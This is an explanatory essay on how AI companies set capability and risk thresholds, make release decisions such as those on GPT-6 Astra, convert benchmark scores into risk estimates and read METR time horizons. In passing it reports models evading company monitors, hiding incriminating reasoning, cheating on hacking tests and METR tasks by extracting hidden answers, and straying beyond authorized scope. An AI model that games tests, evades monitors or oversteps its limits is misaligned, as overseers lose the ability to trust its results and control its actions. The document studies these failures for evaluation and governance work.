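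AI companies have mostly set capability thresholds instead, because they can test what a model can do more reliably than they can estimate the harm that would follow. Koessler and colleagues accept this for now. They recommend that a company choose a risk threshold, use it to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They advise against making the risk threshold the sole basis of a strict rule, at least until risk estimates improve.

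They support setting a risk threshold partly because it guards against motivated reasoning. A company that has written down how much risk it will accept finds it harder to persuade itself later that whatever risk it faces is acceptable. But they also warn that a limit gives people a reason to produce artificially low estimates. Any score that settles a decision creates a similar incentive. If 50% blocks a launch and 49% does not, people who want to launch will put pressure on the measurement instead of the decision, and a director is much less likely to notice it there.

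### How tightly the companies bind themselves

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* mixes firm rules with judgment. When a benchmark score passes an indicative threshold, OpenAI still makes a "holistic judgment" about whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, considering factors such as how sound the tests were. A model judged to be at the High level must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level must have them during development too. But deciding which safeguards are sufficient also takes judgment, and the chief executive can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice on it.

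OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, conclude that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor. Before the April 2025 revision, OpenAI had made a stricter commitment not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025).

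Anthropic moved in the same direction in February 2026. Its earlier policy included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. There is a serious argument for that condition, since a pause by the most careful company could let a less careful one get ahead. But the decision now depends partly on the size of Anthropic's lead, which tests of its own model can't measure and which a company in a race has an incentive to underestimate.

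Google DeepMind sets an early warning below its main threshold. In 2025 Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed the early warning for cyberattacks, and that it had sped up its precautions in case a later version reached the threshold. This is a good use for a score too uncertain to stop a release, because engineers can start on safeguards while others still argue about what the score means. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) object in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that Google alone decides where the threshold lies, whether a model has crossed it and what to do next. They want independent bodies to help set such thresholds and every response plan to include refusing a release.

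*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The scores involve subjective judgment and measure what companies wrote down, so a company with careful habits but a vague document would score badly. Anthropic's 34% also predates its February revision, so it no longer describes the current policy.

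Vague wording has legal consequences too. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. If a framework says only that the company "may consider" a pause, the company can hardly violate it by not pausing. The law could therefore reward vagueness unless regulators also require a minimum level of commitment.

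### GPT-6 Astra

The Astra decision tested the most strictly worded part of OpenAI's framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, staff concluded on the night of 6 August that they could not rule out the Critical level. The company announced this the next day and let work on Astra continue where it already met the stricter security requirements.

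The framework's default was to halt development until OpenAI had specified Critical-level safeguards, but the 2025 document gave example safeguards only for the High level. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still planning the rewrite when Astra arrived. As far as the published documents show, it therefore wrote much of the standard in August, when it already had the model the standard would apply to.

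Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on what "specified" means. If the security requirements of early August were enough, OpenAI did not need to halt everything, but if they were only a first draft, it arguably should have. The framework does not settle the point, so an outsider cannot show whether OpenAI complied. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new requirements brought great cost and delay to research, and estimates that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

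Benchmark scores played a modest part in the final Critical finding. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks on known software flaws. Staff were concerned that the model might have seen the material in training, so they built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. While working on these, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also built one attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-protected operating system.

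OpenAI did not state what score would have counted as Critical, but a score would probably have added little by then. Critical can mean finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems, and the experts had already seen Astra do this in a browser and an operating system. It was still a matter of judgment how many systems counted as "many".

An agreed number would have been more useful for the safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to identify how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. In September it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not report the level it had required. The remaining 8.5% may be acceptable because further filters back up the model, or far too high if an attacker can try thousands of times. Without the required level, readers can tell only that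 Astra did better than its predecessor. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 revision, had already complained that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse.

Other results conflicted. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. There was no formula for trading one result against the other, so OpenAI had to weigh them itself. It released the model but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

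On 9 September, six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI expanded its section on the limits of the alignment tests to warn that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Decision-makers needed that caveat before the release. They may well have had it, but the public record does not show whether they did.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September OpenAI made the opposite decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the release because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stick to what it was authorized to do.

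Outsiders cannot tell from the available reports how often this happened, what rate OpenAI would have accepted, or whether it had chosen a limit before the tests. So they don't know whether a rule blocked the release or executives looked at the results and chose to wait. OpenAI's staff know what the next model must achieve only if there was a rule; otherwise, another executive could look at the same results and launch.

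The decision does at least fit the framework, which requires OpenAI to show that a model this capable will not do severe harm on its own initiative. OpenAI can argue this by showing that the model reliably follows instructions, but not if the model strays outside its scope. OpenAI could have relied on monitoring instead, but that was presumably harder to defend so soon after it had reported that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors. Shelving a finished model is also expensive, so the episode is some evidence that internal test results can lead OpenAI to stop a launch even when it has published no binding limit.

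### What happens when people can overrule a formula

Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies in which professionals and simple formulas predicted outcomes such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the professionals. Grove, Zald and colleagues combined 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. The formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in only 6% to 16%.

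Meehl also described when someone should overrule a formula. Suppose the formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, but his doctor knows that he has just broken his leg. The broken leg is rare, plainly relevant and missing from the formula, so the doctor should ignore the prediction. But people think they have found exceptions like this much more often than they occur.

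People also give up on formulas for poor reasons. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and let them choose between a statistical model's forecasts and human ones. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the humans. Depending on the task, the human forecasts had 15% to 97% more error than the model's.

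*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) found that people were more willing to use a model's forecasts if they could adjust them, even slightly. About a third of participants chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, about as many people chose the model with a limit of 2 points as with a limit of 10.

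*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to contradict this. Participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their guess. They moved 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% of the way toward the same advice when they thought it came from other people. The two sets of findings are compatible if people trust an algorithm until they see it fail, since these participants had not seen it fail. But in another of the paper's experiments, US national security professionals gave an algorithm's advice less weight than members of the public did, and were less accurate as a result. Those professionals are probably the most similar of these groups to the officials who will read an AI evaluation.

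In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. For low and moderate scores, the default was release without money bail. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that judges departed from the default about two-thirds of the time. Releases rose only slightly, and judges drifted back toward their old habits over the years. Missed court dates and crimes by released defendants also increased.

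*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined whether overrides like these help. In the bail system it covers, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, and seemed to use relevant information it lacked and to react less to dramatic events. A ban on overrides would have stopped these judges too, and nobody could have identified them without records of each judge's decisions.

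### Few decisions, and outcomes that nobody sees

This research favors formulas tested against many known outcomes, and AI companies have no such formulas. Bail algorithms draw on the records of very many defendants, while an AI company makes a handful of major release decisions a year, each about a model unlike the last. Nobody has shown that a score of 60% on a hacking benchmark predicts any particular number of serious attacks. An analyst who cites Meehl to persuade a chief executive to follow the benchmark result overstates the evidence.

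The outcomes are often missing too. A judge never learns whether a defendant she detained would have committed a crime. When a company holds back a model, nobody finds out what harm it would have done. When attackers use a model the company released, their victims may never know that AI was involved. Angelova and colleagues could partly get around the problem of missing outcomes because courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, but decisions about releasing AI models aren't randomly assigned to chief executives.

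How people respond to a recommendation probably does carry over. They discard it after one visible mistake, accept it more readily if they keep some control, and go back to their old habits if nobody checks. An agreed rule is also useful even if the scores predict poorly, because it records what the company considered too dangerous at a time when it had no finished product or launch date. A default that named people can override for a written reason is still risk-informed in the NRC's sense, so a company can have that benefit without treating its scores as exact.

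### Writing the default actions before testing

The decision-maker and the analysts can fill in a table like this one before the first test. It uses invented numbers for a test in which the model tries to write working attacks on 20 recently disclosed software flaws.

| Result | Default action | Who may relax it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 working attacks, and expert testers find nothing worse | Release with standard safeguards | Nobody needs to |
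| 4–10 working attacks | Hold for up to 21 days while outside experts investigate. If they cannot rule out the dangerous ability, act as for 11 or more | The chief executive, after sending a written reason to the board's safety committee |
| 11 or more, or any working attack on a previously unknown flaw | No release until the safeguards reach their own agreed levels | Only the board's safety committee |
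| The test was faulty or incomplete, or the model may have underperformed on purpose | Act as for 4–10 | The chief executive, on the same terms |

People most often forget to plan for unclear results. OpenAI already treated "cannot rule out" as over the threshold, which must have helped it to act on Astra within a day. A table also needs to cover broken tests. Astra's training data might have included the ExploitBench material, so OpenAI reasonably built a version from more recent flaws. But a company that replaces a test after seeing the result should show the decision-maker both results and explain the change, because it could also replace a test to escape a bad score.

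The safeguards need their own target figures. Under the paired conditions that Stelling and colleagues describe, if a measure of risk reaches one set level, a measure of the safeguards must reach another. If the company cannot get its safeguards to that level, it pauses. With these conditions in place, a board could have compared Astra's 91.5% refusal rate with a target as well as with the previous model's rate.

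It should be easier to add a precaution than to remove one. In the table above, anyone on the safety team can ask for more testing, but only someone senior can relax a default. Ideally that person would not be responsible for the launch date, though a small company may not have anyone like that.

A default works best when it includes a deadline and makes clear who has to prove what. One of OpenAI's new monitoring rules from August does both. If the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They don't need proof that the model did something wrong, so they are expected to pause even if they still disagree about what happened.

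Anyone who overrides a default should write down the reason before the release. A useful reason includes a fact missing from the table, the evidence for it, and what would show that it was wrong. "The test included six flaws that do not exist in any product people still use" is a useful reason because people can check it later, which they can't do with "We are comfortable with the overall risk." A competitor's launch is predictable, so the company should decide whether it counts when writing the table, rather than in the week of the decision.

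### Checking how the overrides turned out

If a company records when its leaders override analysts' advice, it can compare the outcomes of overriding and following it. In a hypothetical case, analysts advise a company over five years to add safeguards before 46 planned launches, including small updates and new features. The leaders override the advice 10 times and launch at once. They follow it 36 times, but 6 of those launches never happen, which leaves 30 to compare with the 10 overrides. The company counts how many launches in each group led to a serious misuse incident within six months.

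| Test result | Advice overridden | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Just over the threshold | 1 incident in 8 launches (13%) | 1 incident in 10 launches (10%) |
| Far over the threshold | 2 incidents in 2 launches (100%) | 2 incidents in 20 launches (10%) |
| All launches | 3 incidents in 10 launches (30%) | 3 incidents in 30 launches (10%) |

The rate of incidents was three times as high among launches where leaders overrode the analysts, but the overrides may not be the cause. Even if overrides made no difference, chance alone would put at least three of the six incidents among those ten launches about 15% of the time. The leaders may also have been most impatient to launch the most popular products, which attract more attackers whatever the safeguards. And if the six products that never launched were the most dangerous, the group that followed the advice looks safer than it would have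 had those products launched.

The separate rows are more informative than the total. Just over the threshold, the two rates are almost the same. Nearly all the overall difference comes from two launches far over the threshold, both of which went wrong. A reviewer could reasonably suggest that the leaders keep their discretion near the threshold and need the board's agreement for launches far over it. She could not conclude that overrides near the threshold are safe, because one more incident there would double the rate to 25%.

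With so few cases, the company will probably learn more from the written reasons than from the rates. Someone who took no part in the decision can check whether the stated fact was true, whether the analysts had overlooked it, and whether it justified the override on the evidence available that day. The reviewer should also read the overrides that ended well, since some of them were lucky. If the same reason keeps coming up and proving correct, the analysts should add it to the table so that the leaders can act on it without an override.

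## Turning a test score into a statement about risk

A company that holds back any model that writes working attacks for at least 11 of 20 flaws should be able to explain why it chose 11 rather than 8 or 15. To do that, it has to connect the score to harm. Suppose its next model scores 12. A director who hears only that score knows that the model exceeded the threshold, but not how many more break-ins to expect if the company releases it anyway, or how many a better filter would prevent.

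Kevin Wei of RAND complained to a policy audience in Washington that many evaluations produce only a number, so nobody can tell what it means for real-world risk (*Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, 2025). Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score is an input to a risk model (an explicit chain of steps from an ability to a harm), while the decision-maker needs the output, which is how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

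### How realistic the test was

RAND ranks evaluations on what Wei calls a ladder. Tests on higher rungs are closer to what someone would really do with the model, but they take more money, time and expertise.

| Type of test | What happens | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | The model picks from listed answers | Whether it could produce the answer without the list |
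| Open-ended questions | The model writes its own answer | Whether it could carry out a plan with many steps |
| Long-form tasks | The model works through the steps toward a complex goal, alone or with some help | Whether it would succeed outside the test environment, and whether people could use it to do so |
| Human uplift studies | People attempt a task, some with the model and some without | Whether real attackers resemble the participants, and how many would try |

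The test with 20 flaws belongs on the third rung because the model has to write a working attack. The test still omits much of what a criminal faces, since the flaws are already public and nobody is watching the target for intruders. A company with three weeks until launch probably can't run a human trial instead, but it can tell the director what kind of test produced the score. Otherwise, a 60% on a multiple-choice quiz looks the same on a slide as a 60% on a long-form task.

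Wei advises evaluators to choose abilities that officials already care about, and to tie the results to something officials control, such as export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention. Wei bases this advice on experience and cites no study of what persuades officials. Wei also acknowledges that the ability that gets attention may not be the most worrying one. An analyst who picks a test because it will get attention should tell the official so, since the official will otherwise assume that it covers the worst danger.

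### The baseline

The risk added by a new model that can write 12 of 20 test attacks depends on what attackers could already do. If a skilled person with last year's model can write 11 of them, the new model changes little, but if that person can write only 2, it changes a lot.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A director deciding on one release needs to know what attackers would use if the company held the model back, including rivals' models and downloadable ones. A minister deciding whether hospitals need better defenses needs to know how far the whole technology has come, which requires a fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools in OpenAI's definition of High. If analysts give her only the comparison with last year, she may never see a large change even as small ones add up, a problem Wei calls the boiling frog scenario. Suppose each of six releases makes attackers 10% more successful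 than the previous one did. Developers could truthfully report a small increase in every system card, but attackers would end up 77% more successful than at the start.

A human baseline needs a description of the people tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that developers may claim a model scored "above human average" without defining how expert those humans were. Outscoring undergraduates on a virology test is very different from outscoring virologists. A missing baseline also mattered in the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

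### What the result rules in or out

McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which results would be strong enough to "rule in" a dangerous ability, showing that the model has it, or to "rule out" the ability, showing that the model lacks it. Many tests can do only one of these. Failing an easy biology quiz can help rule an ability out, but passing does not rule it in. Success on a hard, realistic test shows that the model has the ability, as when GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but failure may only mean that the testers gave up too early.

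The 12 working attacks show that the model can exploit some known flaws. They don't establish whether it can find new flaws or run a whole criminal operation. An analyst who writes only "12 out of 20, above threshold" leaves the director to guess which of these abilities the test demonstrated.

Low scores need particular care because they can mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers elicited it badly, or that safeguards were on during the test. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers sometimes report results only for models with safeguards already applied, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone finds a jailbreak.

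### From ability to harm

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, divide risk modeling into two parts. Scenario building lays out the steps that lead from a hazard to a harm. Risk estimation then gives each step a likelihood and a severity. They argue that estimates miss parts of the risk unless they are based on a scenario, and that people need the estimates to compare options.

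For a scenario in which criminals break into a company's network, lock its files and demand payment, a simple model needs four inputs:

*expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × share of attempts that safeguards fail to stop × harm per success*

In this hypothetical example, criminals attempt 200 cyberattacks a year without the new model. To succeed, they need working attack code and must then complete the remaining steps, such as spreading through the network unnoticed and collecting the money. They get the code working in 10% of attempts and complete the remaining steps in 20% of those, so 2% of attempts, or 4 a year, succeed. At $5 million each, the expected harm is $20 million a year.

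The test score affects only the first of these steps. The model scored 60%, but real targets are better defended than test ones and some criminals will use the model badly, so experts judge that attackers would get the code working in 30% of attempts. The other steps are as hard as before, and attackers who reach them still have a 20% chance of completing them all. The overall chance of success is 30% × 20%, or 6%, three times what it was. This estimate depends on the experts' judgment that 60% in the test means 30% outside it, which we can't check by calculation.

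Easier attacks also attract newcomers, who might make another 100 attempts a year. If the model had no safeguards, 300 attempts would produce 18 successes and $90 million of harm.

Now suppose that safeguards fail to stop 20% of the attempts to use the model. The formula gives 300 × 6% × 20% × $5 million, or $18 million. This leaves out the criminals whom the safeguards turn away. Newcomers may give up, but experienced criminals can go back to their old tools, and the analyst has to count the harm they do with them. An analyst who omitted that harm would conclude that releasing the model makes companies safer, because $18 million is less than the $20 million of harm without the model.

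| Hypothetical figures for one year | No model | Model without safeguards | Model with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that use the model (6% succeed) | 0 | 300 | 60 |
| Attempts that use older tools (2% succeed) | 200 | 0 | 160 |
| Expected successes | 4 | 18 | 6.8 |
| Expected harm at $5 million per success | $20 million | $90 million | $34 million |

On these numbers, releasing the model with safeguards adds $14 million of harm a year. The analyst can find out which input matters most by changing each one from a low guess to a high one while keeping the others fixed.

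| Hypothetical input | Low and high guesses | Added harm a year | Increase over no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers' attempts | 20 to 400 | $9.2 million to $32 million | 46% to 160% |
| Chance of success with the model | 4% to 9% | $8 million to $23 million | 40% to 115% |
| Share that safeguards fail to stop | 5% to 60% | $3.5 million to $42 million | 18% to 210% |
| Harm per success | $1 million to $50 million | $2.8 million to $140 million | 70% throughout |

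The added harm in dollars depends most on the harm from each successful break-in, which no test of the model measures. But if the model doesn't make each break-in more costly, that figure cancels out of the percentage increase. The model then adds 70% to the harm whether a break-in costs $1 million or $50 million. The percentage depends most on the safeguards, so a company with money for one more study should spend it on testing them, even though its staff may find it more natural to build a harder hacking test.

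Multiplying averages can also hide a connection between the inputs. Touzet and colleagues complain that published estimates tend to overlook such connections. In this example, the people who can get round the safeguards are probably better hackers than the rest. If 10% of their attempts succeed instead of 6%, the 60 attempts that use the model produce 6 successes instead of 3.6.

### The options

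Wei wants analysts to show officials what they can do with a number, so the estimate should cover each option and not just the model. In the hypothetical case, suppose that limiting the model to customers whose identity the company has checked would cut the share that safeguards fail to stop from 20% to 5%. The analyst could then tell the director:

"Criminals now carry out about 4 successful attacks of this kind a year. We expect about 7 if we release the model with its current safeguards, and about 5 if we also limit it to customers we have checked. The estimate depends most on how well the safeguards hold."

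The director can argue with that statement, which is hard to do with "12 out of 20". She might ask what downsides the restriction would have, or why the analysts think newcomers would give up so easily. She will also want to know what good the model would do. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) concluded that decision-makers should consider benefits alongside risks, but that nobody can yet measure the benefits well enough for a reliable comparison. Until that changes, the analyst should explain that the estimate covers only risks, and should not imply that any added harm is reason enough to stop.

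### How people have tried it

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute applied this approach to biological weapons in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%. If an AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the median rose to 1.5%. If safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders were also in place, it fell to 0.4%.

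The three forecasts are useful to an official because they connect a result testers can observe to a risk, and that risk to measures a government can take. They also show that most of the added risk might be avoidable. But nobody can check them against outcomes, since even at 1.5% a year such an epidemic would happen about once in 67 years.

One of the study's forecasts has been checked. The median expert did not expect an AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but testing with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio indicated that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. This does not necessarily mean that the risk had already reached 1.5%, because the experts made their estimates while picturing an event several years away, when other tools and defenses might also have changed. But the experts may have been wrong about other aspects of AI too, since their median forecast of its pace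 was off by five years or more.

SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) is closer to the hacking example. It presents nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. Each divides the attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. Human experts, and language models playing the role of experts, converted scores on two hacking benchmarks into these inputs. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the estimated ranges to produce a range of results. AI helped attackers in all nine models, but in different ways, so a safeguard that works well against one kind of attack might do little against another.

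Converting benchmark scores into model inputs is the weakest step, as it was in the hypothetical case. Touzet and colleagues list "validated mappings from lab capability evaluations to real-world risk" among the things future research still has to supply. For now, SaferAI's models are probably better for comparing safeguards than for estimating how many attacks a minister should expect.

### When the estimate is too uncertain

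An official might reasonably answer that nobody knows these inputs well enough to multiply them. If each of the four could be off by a factor of three, the product could be off by a factor of 81. The errors will rarely all be in the same direction, but even the *Reactor Safety Study*, which had better data, greatly understated its error bounds.

In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss how to sort AI systems by risk. Caputo and colleagues report that using numbers is the best practice where risk can be modeled, but that for some risks the error bars are unacceptably large. For those risks, they want developers to use systematic scenarios. The most severe tier would be a scenario that has fully come true, and the tiers below it would be partial versions of the same harm. If scenarios won't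 work either, developers would fall back on tiers based on what the system can do.

They thought cyber risk was well suited to numerical estimates. Companies already report many attacks, and small harms will probably appear before large ones because attackers breach weak systems first, so analysts can correct their estimates as they go. Loss of control over an AI system is much harder to quantify, since its outcomes could vary widely. They thought damage to fundamental rights might be impossible to express as a number.

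Scenarios avoid false precision, but a detailed story about an AI that shuts down a power grid can feel more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. Scenarios also don't help a director much in choosing between two safeguards that would each prevent part of the harm. An analyst can still get some use from numbers by asking whether the decision would change within the plausible range. Suppose the yearly risk is plausibly between 0.1% and 3%. If a minister would require DNA screening at either end of that range, the uncertainty need not delay her. If she would require it only above 1%, the estimate can't settle the question, and the analyst should tell her so before she relies on it.

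### METR's time horizon

A risk model takes work to explain, so people have also looked for a score that lay readers can understand on its own. The best known comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wrote that the real-world meaning of benchmark results remained unclear, and proposed describing the tasks a model can complete by how long the same tasks take people. METR's announcement of the same name (2025) explained that task length seemed a good measure because AI agents appeared to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

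METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the human time. In a simplified form, the curve is:

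*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)*

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half.

The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, often by a lot. If a hypothetical model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 80% horizon is 3 hours when *b* is 1 and only 45 minutes when *b* is 0.5. A chief executive who hears "12 hours" and plans to hand over 12-hour jobs should expect half of them to fail. Some work needs far more than 80% reliability, but METR can't say how long a task a model would complete 99% of the time. One of the measure's main developers estimated in a METR note (2026) that measuring this would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

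The 80% horizon is also not a separate check on the 50% horizon, because METR reads both off the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers. If a model improves on very long tasks, the curve can flatten and lower the model's 80% horizon, even if it does no worse on any task.

### What people take it to mean

A model's time horizon describes how hard a task is, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours. Thinking it does is the most common mistake, and the first one METR corrects on its website.

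Another mistake is to treat the time horizon as a limit below which the model always succeeds. Even Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the figure as based on "the longest task that the model can complete", just before explaining the curve correctly. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager therefore needs to know which tasks the model fails, since trying again won't help with many of them.

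The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The METR note reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on looking at a screen, and puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within software, METR compares its two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Epoch AI pointed out that when the best system had a horizon of about an hour, people still had to write emails, even though most take less than an hour.

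Journalists often turn the trend into a general statement about intelligence. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) attributed to METR the claim that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. The doubling was in the length of certain software tasks. According to the METR note, doubling the horizon does not double how much work AI can automate, partly because the remaining failures may take more human effort to fix. Equal steps on the chart also may not be equally hard. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

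People also read the figures as far more exact than they are. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The developer who wrote the note had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting a modeling mistake had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. By May METR was warning on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the test had too few tasks that long.

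### A sound trend and weak readings

Critics have focused on the tasks and the human testers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* called the tasks contrived and the group of testers small and biased. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models advanced during 2025. METR's developer agreed that the shortage of long tasks was becoming a problem.

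These problems affect the trend less than the individual readings. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the normal difference between one person and another, could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR's developer had likewise written that the long-run trend mattered more than the exact figure for any model. The chart is therefore useful to a minister planning for the next three years, but much less useful for a release decision, which concerns a single model.

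Models have shorter time horizons on real work inside AI companies than on METR's chart. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculated from such data that models reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview reached 80% success on tasks of about 4 hours.

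Part of this gap comes from the way people measure time. An OpenAI researcher may finish in one hour what takes METR's contractors several, so "an hour of work" means different things in the two sets of figures. Naam allows for up to a tenfold difference for this reason, but finds gaps of 33 and 41 times between horizons projected from METR's data and those inside the companies. The 16-minute figure also includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. His title goes too far, since he accepts that the charts may be accurate for the benchmark. But he gives a good reason not to tell a board that a model with a four-hour horizon can take over half a day of an engineer's work.

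METR has been trying to close the gap. Its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are harder to chart, but a director who saw only the hours would not learn that the models' judgment is weaker than their coding.

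### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its public release and found that it cheated more than any public model METR had run on the same test software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid code in its early submissions to learn about the tests it would face. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but the result here depended heavily on that choice.

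| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The lowest value may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The highest value includes credit for work the model never did. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, so the interval for that method extends to more than five years of full-time work. An average of the three values would be meaningless, and METR considered none of them a robust measurement.

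Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* noted that the standard figure, 11.3 hours, was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A reader who saw only that figure would probably have felt reassured, while one who saw only the 270 hours might have called for an emergency meeting.

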